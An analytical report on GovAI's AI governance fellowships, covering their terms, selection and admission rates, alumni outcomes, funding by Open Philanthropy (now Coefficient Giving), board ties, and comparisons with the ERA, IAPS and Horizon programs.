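# GovAI's fellowships in AI governance: funding, peer programs and influence on the field

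## What GovAI's fellowships offer, whom they admit and where alumni go

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. It works on AI governance, the study and making of the laws, policies, standards and company practices that guide how people develop and use AI. GovAI publishes research, advises governments and AI companies, and runs programs for people who want to work in the field. The largest program is the Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month full-time post that drew 18,000 applications in 2025 for about eighty places. GovAI also takes on Research Scholars for one-year visiting positions and teaches a part-time course for policy staff.

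Funders call spending on programs like these "field-building". They hope to increase the number, skill and connections of the people in a field, whereas an ordinary research grant pays for a specific piece of research. The fellowships are one stage of a talent pipeline, the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter a field.

In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), executive director Ben Garfinkel writes that decision-makers often lack essential information about what AI systems can do and what policy options exist, and that the more basic problem is a shortage of expertise and staff, above all in government. The case for the programs rests on this shortage, which GovAI describes but doesn't measure. The number of applicants shows that many people want the work, so the shortage must be of people with enough knowledge and professional contacts for a ministry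 or a standards body to hire them. A short fellowship could plausibly provide some of both.

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale University in 2016, and it published its first research agenda in 2018. It later moved to the University of Oxford, then left the university and became a nonprofit in 2021. For the next three years, Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal status and handles much of its administration. Effective Ventures grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. GovAI completed its separation from Effective Ventures in 2024 and set up its own American charity, which controls a British subsidiary (GovAI, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025). It moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025 and opened its first Washington fellowship that October.

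### The programs and their terms

Both 2027 rounds of the Seasonal Fellowship last twelve weeks. The winter round runs from 18 January to 9 April and the summer round from 7 June to 27 August, in London and Washington. London fellows choose between a Research Track and an Applied Track.

Fellows on the Research Track choose their own topics. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, each fellow works with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network, spends the first two weeks reading around the field, and then settles on a proposal with the supervisor's help. Fellows may produce a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, and research managers help them decide what to produce and for whom. GovAI also arranges weekly seminars, question sessions with experts, skills workshops, and meetings where fellows criticise one another's drafts.

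GovAI first tried the newer Applied Track in summer 2026, after concluding that the field was short of people in roles other than research: operations and communications staff, research and program managers, and people who deal with policymakers. Applied fellows take on projects that GovAI or a partner organisation has pitched. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects such as running an event series, planning an AI safety organisation's outreach and branding, designing a training program for policymakers, and building internal software for an organisation's routine work. The partners in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. For summer 2027, GovAI also names Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, which both fund GovAI, as past partners. The Research Track is for people who want to do policy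 research or present research to policymakers, because GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement.

The Washington edition follows the research model but is designed for careers in American policy. It is less open to foreigners than the London editions. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* requires applicants to already have the right to work in the United States, and GovAI does not sponsor visas for it. GovAI can sometimes arrange a part-time version, at a proportionate salary, for congressional staff, think-tank researchers and other Washington professionals. GovAI also welcomes promising undergraduates.

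| Program | Length | Pay | Who can come from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellowship, London (both tracks) | 12 weeks, full-time | £12,000 | GovAI sponsors three-month UK work visas |
| Seasonal Fellowship, Washington | 12 weeks, usually full-time | $21,000 | Nobody without an existing US right to work |
| Research Scholar | 12 months | Typically £75,000–95,000 in London, $100,000–150,000 in Washington | GovAI can sponsor UK visas, and US visas only in exceptional cases |
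| U.S. AI Policy Program | 12 weeks, about 5 hours a week | None; the course is free | Open only to US government and think-tank staff |

The fellowship pay in the table comes from the winter 2027 calls. GovAI also provides travel support, a desk and weekday lunches. The London salary is £1,000 a week, equivalent to £52,000 a year, and the Washington stipend is equivalent to $91,000 a year. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* offered £9,000, so London pay has risen by a third in three years. But a mid-career professional may still have to give up a job for twelve weeks of pay, with nothing guaranteed afterwards. GovAI says it can sometimes adjust the terms for senior candidates.

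The Research Scholar post is closer to an ordinary job. GovAI's *Research Scholar* call of July 2026 describes a twelve-month contract that GovAI does not renew, though scholars may apply for its longer staff positions. Scholars typically meet their supervisor every week or two, and each also has a mentor and a research manager. They can write papers, advise officials, organise meetings or start a new organisation. Some work inside another institution on secondment while keeping their GovAI post. Recent hosts include Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates policy.

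GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and planned to support 18 to 20 in 2026. Its *Team* page listed 14 Research Scholars and one Senior Research Scholar in late November 2026, but that count leaves out anyone who finished earlier in the year, so GovAI may still have met its target.

The part-time course has changed its audience. Sixteen people completed the remote version in 2025, and 90% of those who answered the closing survey said they would strongly recommend it, though this figure only measures satisfaction in a very small group. The autumn 2026 edition, the U.S. AI Policy Program, admitted executive and legislative branch staff and think tank researchers. Participants read for three hours a week and met for two, in Washington or online. GovAI lets them list the course on a résumé only if they attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an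 oral exam. None of the calls for the full-time fellowships includes a comparable final test.

### How GovAI selects fellows

The three winter 2027 calls describe the same process. Candidates sent a written application by 12 July 2026. GovAI then chose some of them to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about twenty minutes to qualify for a paid remote work test in August. An interview and reference checks followed in September, with final decisions due in October. Research Scholars go through a similar sequence, with two interviews and, for some lines of work, a second paid test.

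GovAI sets no degree requirement. For the Research Track, it looks for clear and even-handed writing, useful expertise, and good judgement about which research questions are feasible and worth pursuing. It also assesses "team fit", which covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. Applied candidates must show excellence in their own line of work rather than in research.

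GovAI doesn't publish how many people pass each stage, but the number of applications implies that nearly all rejections happen in the early stages. If GovAI gave the paid work test to five candidates for every place in 2025, about 400 people would have taken it. GovAI would have rejected the other 98% or so of applicants based on a form and, for some, a twenty-minute test, before they reached the stages that most resemble the actual work.

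### How hard it is to get in

GovAI reported 670 applications to the Seasonal Fellowship in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. The number of fellows a little more than tripled over the same period. The table below lists 24 fellows for 2023, a figure inferred from GovAI's description of its 36 fellows in 2024 as a 50% increase.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of that year's applications | Fellows as a share of the previous year's applications |
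|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | about 24 | 3.6% | no figure |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% | 5.4% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% | 0.84% |
| 2026 | no figure | about 100 (plan) | no figure | 0.56% |

The last column accounts for people applying well before they arrive. Both deadlines for the 2027 fellowships fell in 2026, so on the current timetable a whole year's applications are for the following year's cohorts. Earlier timetables may have differed, and the Washington cohort of October 2025 may well have applied that same year. The true admission rate for 2025 therefore probably lies between 0.45% and 0.84%. By either calculation, the rate has fallen from a few percent to less than 1%, but the usual same-year calculation may make the 2025 round look more competitive than it was.

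The number of applications may also exceed the number of applicants, because anyone who applied to both London and Washington, or to two rounds in one year, may have been counted twice.

Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives the number of full-time fellows as 74, but the section on talent programs gives it as 81. GovAI does not explain the difference. Part-time fellows in Washington might account for it, but that is a guess. Of the two figures, only 81 matches the 125% growth over 2024 that GovAI reports. With 74 fellows, the 2025 admission rate would be 0.41% of same-year applications, which is not a substantial difference.

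GovAI planned for around 100 fellows in 2026 but had not published a total for that year's cohorts by late November. In a job advertisement, it puts each Washington cohort at about 20 people and says there will be two a year from now on. The 2026 plan included only one Washington cohort, in the summer. If that cohort had about 20 fellows, the two London cohorts would have needed around 80 between them to reach the planned total.

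Employers can infer from an admission rate this low that a fellow passed a very selective process. The rate is much weaker evidence of the program's quality, because applications can also grow when public interest in AI rises, the job market weakens or advertising improves. In 2024, GovAI noticed more mid-career and late-career applicants moving over from neighbouring fields. The low rate matters for everything below because GovAI must be turning away many people who are nearly as strong as those it admits, and some of them will enter the field anyway.

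### Where alumni go

GovAI says its 2024 fellows went to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, the think tank RAND and Google DeepMind, among other places. For 2025 fellows, it lists the UK AI Security Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. For scholars, it lists the EU AI Office, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI also gave three former scholars longer-term research posts, and one of them, John Halstead, is now its director of research.

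These lists show that the fellowship can lead to such places, but not how often, because GovAI gives no counts. A funder who cares mainly about staffing governments can't tell from the lists whether most alumni end up in a ministry, an AI company or another nonprofit.

The only overall figure on alumni careers is from early 2026, when GovAI reported that about 60% of alumni held longer-term roles in AI governance one year after finishing. The rest were mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field, so some of the remaining 40% are doing work that the program's funders would also welcome.

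The 60% figure is useful, but it describes an older and smaller program. GovAI published it at the start of 2026, when nobody from the 2025 cohorts had been out for a full year, so it must be based on people who finished in 2024 or earlier. It can't include anyone from the Washington edition or the Applied Track. GovAI doesn't say how many alumni the percentage is based on, how it defines a longer-term role, or how many of the 60% work at GovAI itself. It has since built what it calls its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, and could answer these questions by publishing the totals.

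Another fellowship is a common next step across the field. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay manually reviewed the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including GovAI's. He chose programs that he thought could lead straight into a job. Over 10% of the fellows had gone on to a further fellowship, which Clay considers inefficient. His figure pools all nine programs, so it can't be compared with GovAI's 60%.

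The other evidence comes from GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024. The vast majority of respondents said the fellowship had sped up their careers and significantly increased their future impact. On average, they estimated that it had advanced their careers by one year and raised their impact by 50%. They gave much of the credit to the professional contacts they had made, and GovAI responded by planning more alumni events. GovAI's summary of the survey omits the number of respondents, the response rate and the wording of the questions.

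### What the fellowship itself changes

A funder wants to know the fellowship's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between the share of fellows who hold an AI governance job a year later and the share who would have held one had GovAI turned them down. GovAI's 60% figure estimates the first share, but nobody has observed the second. With the same 60% figure, the fellowship would have put 40 in every 100 fellows into the field if the second share were 20%, but 5 in 100 if it were 55%.

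Y0 is probably well above zero, because GovAI selects for writing, expertise, judgement and commitment to the field, which employers in AI governance also want. For the same reason, comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would overstate the fellowship's effect. In an invented example, 60% of fellows but only 15% of rejected applicants work in the field a year later, and 45% of fellows would have done so without the fellowship. The raw gap is 45 points, but only 15 of those come from the fellowship. The other 30 are selection bias, which arises because GovAI picked stronger candidates.

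The alumni survey's question is close to the right one, since a fellow who reports a one-year acceleration is comparing their real career with the one they imagine they would have had without the fellowship. But the imagined career is a guess, and people who enjoyed the program or did well afterwards are probably more willing to answer the survey and more generous in their guesses. "Impact" also has no agreed unit, so one respondent's 50% may have little to do with another's. Other programs face the same difficulty. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 survey responses from alumni of the AI safety research fellowship MATS, warns that a voluntary survey over-represents successful alumni and that their accounts of the program's effect are subjective. GovAI's averages are likewise decent evidence that alumni valued the fellowship, but weak evidence of how large its effect was.

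GovAI could better estimate the fellowship's effect on careers, because its selection process already produces most of the information needed. Before making offers, it could record a single ranking of the finalists, based on the work test, the interview and the references. It could then follow the candidates just above and just below the cutoff for a year or more. Candidates ranked 78th and 84th for 81 places differ very little in ability or ambition. If those who narrowly got a place were much more likely to work in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would be the most likely reason. Researchers could take the outcomes from public career profiles to avoid depending on who replies to a survey. Choosing at random among candidates near the cutoff would make the comparison more reliable, because only chance would determine which of them got a place.

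The method's main limit is sample size. With 20 people on each side of the admission cutoff and about half of them working in the field, the margin of error on the difference is roughly plus or minus 31 percentage points, too wide to tell a large effect from none. Pooling several years until each group had 100 people would reduce it to about 14 points. The result would also apply only to borderline candidates, who may gain more or less from a fellowship than the strongest applicants do. And some of those just below the cutoff would join a different fellowship, so the comparison would show what GovAI adds over the next best option, which many funders would find more useful than its effect compared with no fellowship.

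Even a precise answer would cover the effect on fellows, not on the field. If a fellow takes a post that an equally good outsider would otherwise have filled, the fellow's career has changed but the employer has gained nothing. How often that happens depends on how scarce qualified candidates are, and the argument for these programs assumes that they are scarce. If a ministry can't find a qualified candidate, hiring a fellow adds an official who understands AI, but if two hundred qualified people want the same job, the fellowship mostly decides which of them gets it. GovAI hasn't published a comparison of fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, or any figures on how hard its alumni's posts were to fill.

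## Who pays for GovAI and its peer programs

GovAI's largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI at least $15.8 million between 2020 and June 2025. It also funded the three programs that most resemble GovAI's: ERA, which runs research fellowships on AI risk; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank; and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government.

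### Tracing the money

The funder's grant notices are the best place to start, since they state each grant's amount and purpose. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, publishes many of the same notices. GovAI's annual reports list its total spending and its donors, but not how much each donor gave.

American tax returns supply some of the missing information. A charity like GovAI must make its Form 990 public, which shows its income, spending and the cost of its three largest programs, though it may withhold donors' names. A private foundation files Form 990-PF, which lists the grants it paid during the year separately from those approved but not yet paid. Both forms can appear a year or more after the spending.

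Searching under a program's own name will miss some of its income, because young organisations often receive grants through established charities. Open Philanthropy sent its 2020 grant to GovAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and its next grant, in December 2021, through the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI has had its own American charity only since 2024, so its earlier finances are in other organisations' returns.

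### Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI

The table combines Open Philanthropy's own list, which runs to February 2025, with two later awards.

| Date | Amount | Purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support, intended for visits by three researchers |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Field-building, over two years |
| Between 2021 and 2023 | $50,532 | Workshop on governing AI through computing power |
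| Between 2021 and 2023 | $19,200 | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support, including later additions |
| 2024, probably October | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | General support, over three years |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | General support, over two years |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Field-building |
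| May 2025 | Not stated | Mentioned in the June notice as earlier support |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |
| **Total of stated amounts** | **$15,794,152** | |

The two February 2025 entries, for $2,995,207 and $441,613, are very probably separate. The larger one combines two grants, but Good Ventures describes both as general support. The smaller one was for field-building, and the funder lists it separately. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies grant records, reproduces the smaller award's text, which describes it as a successor to the December 2021 field-building grant. If the two entries did overlap, the total would be $15.4 million.

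Saved copies can show an outdated value for the 2023 grant. Open Philanthropy listed it at $1.5 million in a notice updated in March 2024. After another update in July, Good Ventures listed the same grant at $3 million. The additional $1.5 million was new funding in 2024, but it appears under 2023.

The latest award in these records appears in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). GovAI planned to keep growing in 2026, so it has presumably raised more money since.

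### How much of the budget this covers

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the $6.07 million it reported for 2024. Open Philanthropy's awards in 2025 came to about $6.2 million, or 52% of GovAI's spending that year, excluding a May award of unknown size.

Open Philanthropy may have paid for more or less than 52% of GovAI's 2025 spending, because an award is a commitment, often for more than one year, and the recipient may spend it long after the award date. GovAI was probably still using 2024 money in 2025, and it may have saved some of the June grant for 2026. If it saved half of that grant and used no older money, Open Philanthropy would have covered 41% of 2025 spending. If it spent all $6.2 million plus half of the $2.5 million from 2024, the figure would be 63%.

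Combining 2024 and 2025 gives a steadier estimate because it counts money awarded in late 2024 and spent in 2025 in the same period. Awards of known size dated 2024 or 2025 total $9.7 million, or 54% of the $18 million spent. Including the $1.5 million addition to the 2023 grant raises the share to just over 62%, and the May 2025 award would raise it further. Some of the money may have gone into reserves, which a newly independent charity needs, and in that case the awards covered a smaller share of spending. A reasonable estimate is between half and two-thirds.

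### What the fellowships cost

Fellows' pay takes up a much smaller part of the budget. GovAI doesn't publish the total, but it had 81 fellows in 2025. If 20 of them were in Washington on $21,000 each and 61 were in London on between £9,000 (the amount offered in 2024) and £12,000 (the current amount), their stipends would total between $1.13 million and $1.37 million at $1.30 to the pound. That would be about a tenth of the year's spending.

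This leaves out much of what it takes to run a fellowship. GovAI had a talent team of four by the end of the summer, and it also needed supervisors, visas, desks, and people to handle 18,000 applications. Its accounts group costs by type. In 2025, about 60% of spending ($7.1 million) went to staff, including fellows' pay. About 20% went to facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office, and the remaining 20% or so went to contractors, events, travel and other operating costs.

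The fellowship's full cost, not just the stipends, might be roughly $3.4 million, which is 29% of GovAI's budget, or $42,000 per fellow. Its 81 twelve-week fellowships add up to about 19 years of full-time work. GovAI's regular staff grew from around 30 to 40 during 2025, so fellows accounted for perhaps 35% of the time worked there. The estimate therefore includes 35% of facilities and operating costs, plus four talent staff at an assumed $120,000 each.

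The allocation could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. It includes spending on legal work that has little to do with the fellows and leaves out their supervisors' time. Still, the cost of each additional person in the field depends heavily on the program's counterfactual effect, which is unknown. At $42,000 per fellow, a program that brought in 40 extra people for every 100 fellows would pay about $105,000 for each of them. If it brought in only 5, it would pay $840,000 for each.

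Open Philanthropy's grants don't show what the fellowships cost either, because most of the money is general support, which GovAI may spend on any of its work. Even the two field-building grants cover both research and the talent pipeline. A donor can ask GovAI to spend a gift only on fellowships, but that may free an equal amount of general support for research. It would help if GovAI listed its talent programs as a separate activity on its tax return. GovAI could also publish the figure, since it must already budget for each cohort.

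### GovAI's other donors

For 2024, GovAI named Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and Frank Batten IV as large donors alongside Open Philanthropy, and said several others wished to remain anonymous. For 2025, it named Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and many people who gave through two donation websites. GovAI doesn't say how much any of them gave.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its grant amounts. It runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in which invited evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant more money. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists an award of $756,000 to GovAI, about 6% of GovAI's spending that year. Of this, $60,000 came without a matching condition, and $696,000 is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give.

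SFF introduced matching in 2025 partly to make recipients less dependent on its money, and it raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted matching. The pledge is useful to GovAI mainly as a fundraising tool. At a one-to-one rate, GovAI would have to raise another $696,000 to collect the full amount.

Longview is less independent of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) than it appears in a list of GovAI's donors. It advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, and Open Philanthropy has given it ten grants worth about $22 million, including nearly $16 million in October 2024. Longview's gifts to GovAI may well come from other donors, but GovAI could still lose some of that income if Coefficient Giving stopped supporting Longview.

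In its report on 2024, GovAI said that it relied on a relatively small number of donors and planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to find more. It didn't mention this aim in the following year's report, and listed no fundraiser among its new operations staff. Open Philanthropy's awards equalled 58% of GovAI's spending in 2024 by the dates on the grant notices, or 82% with the addition to the 2023 grant, and at least 52% in 2025. Whether GovAI's reliance on Open Philanthropy fell depends on how one treats that addition and on the size of the May 2025 award.

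### Board ties to the funder

Ajeya Cotra served on GovAI's advisory board for about three years while working at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. Cotra and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, left in 2024, when GovAI turned the advisory board into a formal board of directors. Cotra's role gave Open Philanthropy an unusually close view of the organisation, though it doesn't show that Cotra took part in decisions about the grants.

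Two of the five directors that GovAI lists for 2025 work at institutions that Coefficient Giving has funded, though none holds a post at Coefficient Giving itself. Helen Toner is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* names as a grantee. Toby Ord is a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, to which Open Philanthropy awarded $5.4 million. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field with one dominant funder, but a director who challenged Coefficient Giving might put their own institution's funding at risk as well as GovAI's.

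Another director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was one of the twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. His group of evaluators recommended nothing for GovAI. The largest recommendation for GovAI, $431,000, came from an average of all the evaluators' estimates, which would include his unless he abstained.

### Grants to ERA, IAPS and Horizon

Open Philanthropy awarded ERA £1,876,458, about $2.3 million, for two research fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance. It had already supported ERA in April 2024. Of the grants to these four organisations, this one gives the clearest indication of what fellowships cost, because its use is stated. If the grant covered the full cost, the two programs cost less than $1.2 million each on average, since some of the money paid for the conference.

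IAPS received far more: $11,510,081 over two years, or nearly $5.8 million a year, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the notice, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Like most of GovAI's money, the grant is general support for a think tank that also runs a fellowship, so the fellowship's cost can't be inferred from it. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $572,000 for IAPS, of which $300,000 was a matching pledge. It named Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity, so tax returns should list the money under that name.

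Horizon began with about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2024, it received $150,000 from a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. The fund pooled gifts from more than 2,000 people. Broad support like this could make these programs less dependent on a few large donors, but the fund had granted only a little over $3.5 million in total since August 2022. The fund is closing in 2026, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

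Open Philanthropy funded GovAI and IAPS from its program on risks from advanced AI, and ERA from a separate program for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. A cut to one program might therefore affect only some of the fellowships, but a change of direction by Moskovitz and Tuna could affect all of them.

### What a shared funder means for the programs

Coefficient Giving wouldn't necessarily end its funding abruptly. When Open Philanthropy stopped supporting FABRIC, an education nonprofit, it made a final "exit grant" of $582,000, enough for about a year of operations. A year is enough time to finish the current cohorts and look for other donors, but replacing a main funder that quickly is difficult. SFF's 2025 recommendation for FABRIC was $85,000, about 15% of the exit grant, of which $75,000 depended on matching donations.

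GovAI would have a harder time because it needs much more money. Open Philanthropy awarded it at least $6.2 million in 2025, nearly a fifth of the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for dozens of organisations in that year's round. GovAI could protect its research staff by shrinking the fellowship, which it could do quickly because each cohort lasts only twelve weeks. The fellowship may therefore be more exposed to a funding cut than GovAI itself.

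If several programs lost their grants together, they would all train fewer people. Applicants rejected by one fellowship could no longer count on the others, and the programs would all be approaching the same few remaining donors. A donor who gives to both GovAI and ERA to spread risk is protected against bad management at either, but hardly at all against Coefficient Giving deciding to cut its funding.

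Because the programs share a funder, they compete to persuade the same small group of grant officers, who can compare their budgets and results in private. The officers can use these comparisons to cut duplication, or they can deliberately fund overlapping programs to create more places. Open Philanthropy seems willing to accept some overlap, since it also gave £686,000 to Pivotal Research for fellowships on global catastrophic risks. New programs can compete for the money as well. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, invited applications from anywhere in the world for training programs and general support.

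Programs that draw on the same pool of candidates and supervisors may also bid against one another with the same donor's money. If GovAI raises its stipend and ERA follows, Coefficient Giving may pay more for many of the same people. The higher pay would be worthwhile if it brought in mid-career professionals who couldn't otherwise afford to come, but mostly wasteful if it only moved fellows from one program to another. Coefficient Giving could find out which was happening by asking the programs it funds which other offers their fellows turned down.

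## How the ERA, IAPS and Horizon fellowships compare with GovAI's

ERA and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) run fellowships much like GovAI's, with ten to twelve weeks of supervised work, usually research, for similar pay. The choice between the three is mostly a matter of place, topic and supervisor. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in jobs instead of research projects. It trains them part-time, then pays their salaries for six months or more while they work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

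### ERA

Nandini Shiralkar founded ERA in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge. The initials once stood for Existential Risk Alliance. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Early fellows worked on AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and extreme climate change. ERA shifted its focus to AI in 2024. It counts more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries across all its programs since 2021, but some of them never worked on AI, so the total overstates how many people ERA has trained for AI governance.

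ERA's next fellowship runs in Cambridge from 18 January to 26 March 2027. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in three streams: technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which deals with tools for measuring AI systems and checking that developers follow the rules. Each stream usually has 8 to 12 people, so about a third of the fellows do technical work outside AI governance. The stipend is £10,000, or £1,000 a week, the same rate as GovAI pays in London. ERA sponsors visas and covers travel, but fellows must find and pay for their own housing.

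Each ERA fellow has a weekly one-hour call with an outside mentor, and an ERA research manager keeps the project on track. Fellows present their work at a symposium and submit a written piece, which can be a policy brief, a technical report, documented code or a strategy for founding an organisation.

Applicants to ERA answer short essay questions, which should take about two hours. ERA interviews roughly the top 20%, according to its *About the Fellowship*, then holds a second, shorter interview and contacts references. *About the Fellowship* doesn't mention a work test, which GovAI, IAPS and Horizon all use in some form. ERA probably gets far fewer applications than GovAI's 18,000, since a program could hardly interview a fifth of that many. After the ten weeks, ERA offers its top fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more as Research Scholars, under a scheme separate from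 GovAI's.

### IAPS

IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* requires all fellows to spend the first two weeks, from 22 February, in Washington. They spend the other ten weeks in Washington, in London or working remotely. IAPS doesn't sponsor visas. A fellow in Nairobi, for example, could do most of the program from home but would need to get a US visa for the first two weeks.

IAPS pays fellows $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. A fellow in Washington therefore receives $21,000, the same amount GovAI pays there.

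GovAI and IAPS differ in who chooses the project. Fellows on GovAI's Research Track start from their own question. IAPS normally assigns fellows to work that a supervisor has already started, and accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. This gives newcomers less freedom, but also makes them less likely to spend three months on a question that no policymaker is asking. Mentors have the final say on whom they take. IAPS also has an Applied Track, where past fellows have run policy workshops, helped to assess grant applications and worked on memos.

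The fellowships nominally last three months, but more than half of the most recent cohort extended theirs by 4 to 12 weeks, and many people therefore stay for four or five months.

IAPS (2025) reports choosing 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants that year, an admission rate of about 0.5%, close to GovAI's. It took 12 fellows in 2024 and published biographies of 28 in 2026. It expects to take up to 45 in spring 2027, which would be its largest cohort.

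### Horizon

Horizon recruits specialists in biotechnology and other emerging technologies as well as AI, so not every Horizon fellow works on AI governance. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reposts the call for 2027, which describes three phases. From January to March, fellows train remotely and part-time in how the federal government works, policy analysis and memo writing, and finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, they approach the institutions where they would like to work, and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice. Horizon funds the placement, which usually starts in the summer, and the host institution directs the fellow's work.

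Hosts choose fellows too, so a Horizon fellowship doesn't guarantee a placement in a particular office. But most fellows get several offers, and Horizon reports that nearly all find a host.

Horizon's annual salaries depend on experience, starting at $78,000 for junior fellows and rising to $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a category it added this year. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks and serve six months, so they would earn about $39,000. All fellows must already be eligible to work in the United States.

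The call doesn't give a cohort size or the number of applications. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022. That is perhaps 20 to 25 a year, far fewer than GovAI now takes.

| | GovAI | ERA | IAPS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks, often extended | 6 months (junior) or 12 months, with a possible second term |
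| Place | London or Washington | Cambridge, UK | Washington, London or remote | Washington |
| Pay | £12,000 or $21,000 | £10,000 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 on site | $78,000 to $190,000+ a year, plus $20,000 in stipends |
| Whom it suits | Researchers with their own question; on the Applied Track, operations and communications staff | Researchers in AI safety or governance, including beginners | Professionals moving into AI policy | Technical experts who want to work in American policy |
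| What fellows produce | A paper, report or op-ed, or a practical project | A written output and a symposium talk | A report, or practical policy work | Staff work for the host |
| Who supervises | GovAI staff or an outside expert | An outside mentor and an ERA research manager | A policy expert and an IAPS coordinator | The host institution |
| Cohort size | 81 in 2025, in three cohorts | 30–35 planned for winter 2027 | 29 in 2025; up to 45 planned for spring 2027 | No figure; more than 80 placed since 2022 |
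| Applications | 18,000 in 2025 | No figure | Over 5,600 applicants in 2025 | No figure |
| Stated outcome | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles after a year | Names of alumni, no rate | Names of employers, no rate | Over 90% moved into full-time policy or government roles |

### How a placement differs from a research fellowship

A research fellow leaves with a paper, a supervisor who can vouch for them and a set of contacts. These affect policy only once an official uses the paper or an institution hires the fellow. Most of the value therefore depends on what happens after the program, and little besides the paper remains if the fellow leaves the field.

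A placed fellow works from the first day inside the institution that makes the decisions. Someone in a Senate committee's office might help to prepare a hearing or comment on a draft bill, and that work is useful even if they leave policy a year later. Placements also help with government hiring. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, notes that government recruits slowly and pays technical people much less than companies do. Because Horizon pays the fellow, an office can try out a biologist or a software engineer without a salary budget and see months of their work before deciding whether to hire them.

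A mid-level Horizon fellow costs $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, about seven times GovAI's Washington stipend. Part of the difference is that the Horizon figure covers a longer period; per week, Horizon pays about 65% more. A funder who wants expert staff in government soon may find that worth the money. But placed fellows work on their host's immediate needs, and a congressional office is a poor place to spend three months on a question that will matter in five years. Research fellowships can fund work on such longer-term questions.

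The two models overlap. Horizon's junior fellows may well write papers at their think tanks, and some IAPS fellowships have worked like placements. In IAPS's first cohort, three of the twelve fellows did their projects with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, and all three then joined its staff. The nonprofit had already seen them work, which is probably a better basis for hiring than a paper written elsewhere.

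### Why nobody can rank the programs by retention

Horizon's figure of over 90% includes any full-time role in policy or government, while GovAI's 60% includes only longer-term roles in AI governance, so the two are not directly comparable.

A fellowship's retention rate depends heavily on how retention is defined. Suppose that of 100 former fellows, 55 have permanent AI governance jobs at public bodies and think tanks, 20 work full-time on other policy, 15 are in graduate school and 10 have left for unrelated work. The retention rate would be 55% under GovAI's definition and 75% under Horizon's. Horizon used to count graduate school as well, which would raise the rate to 90%.

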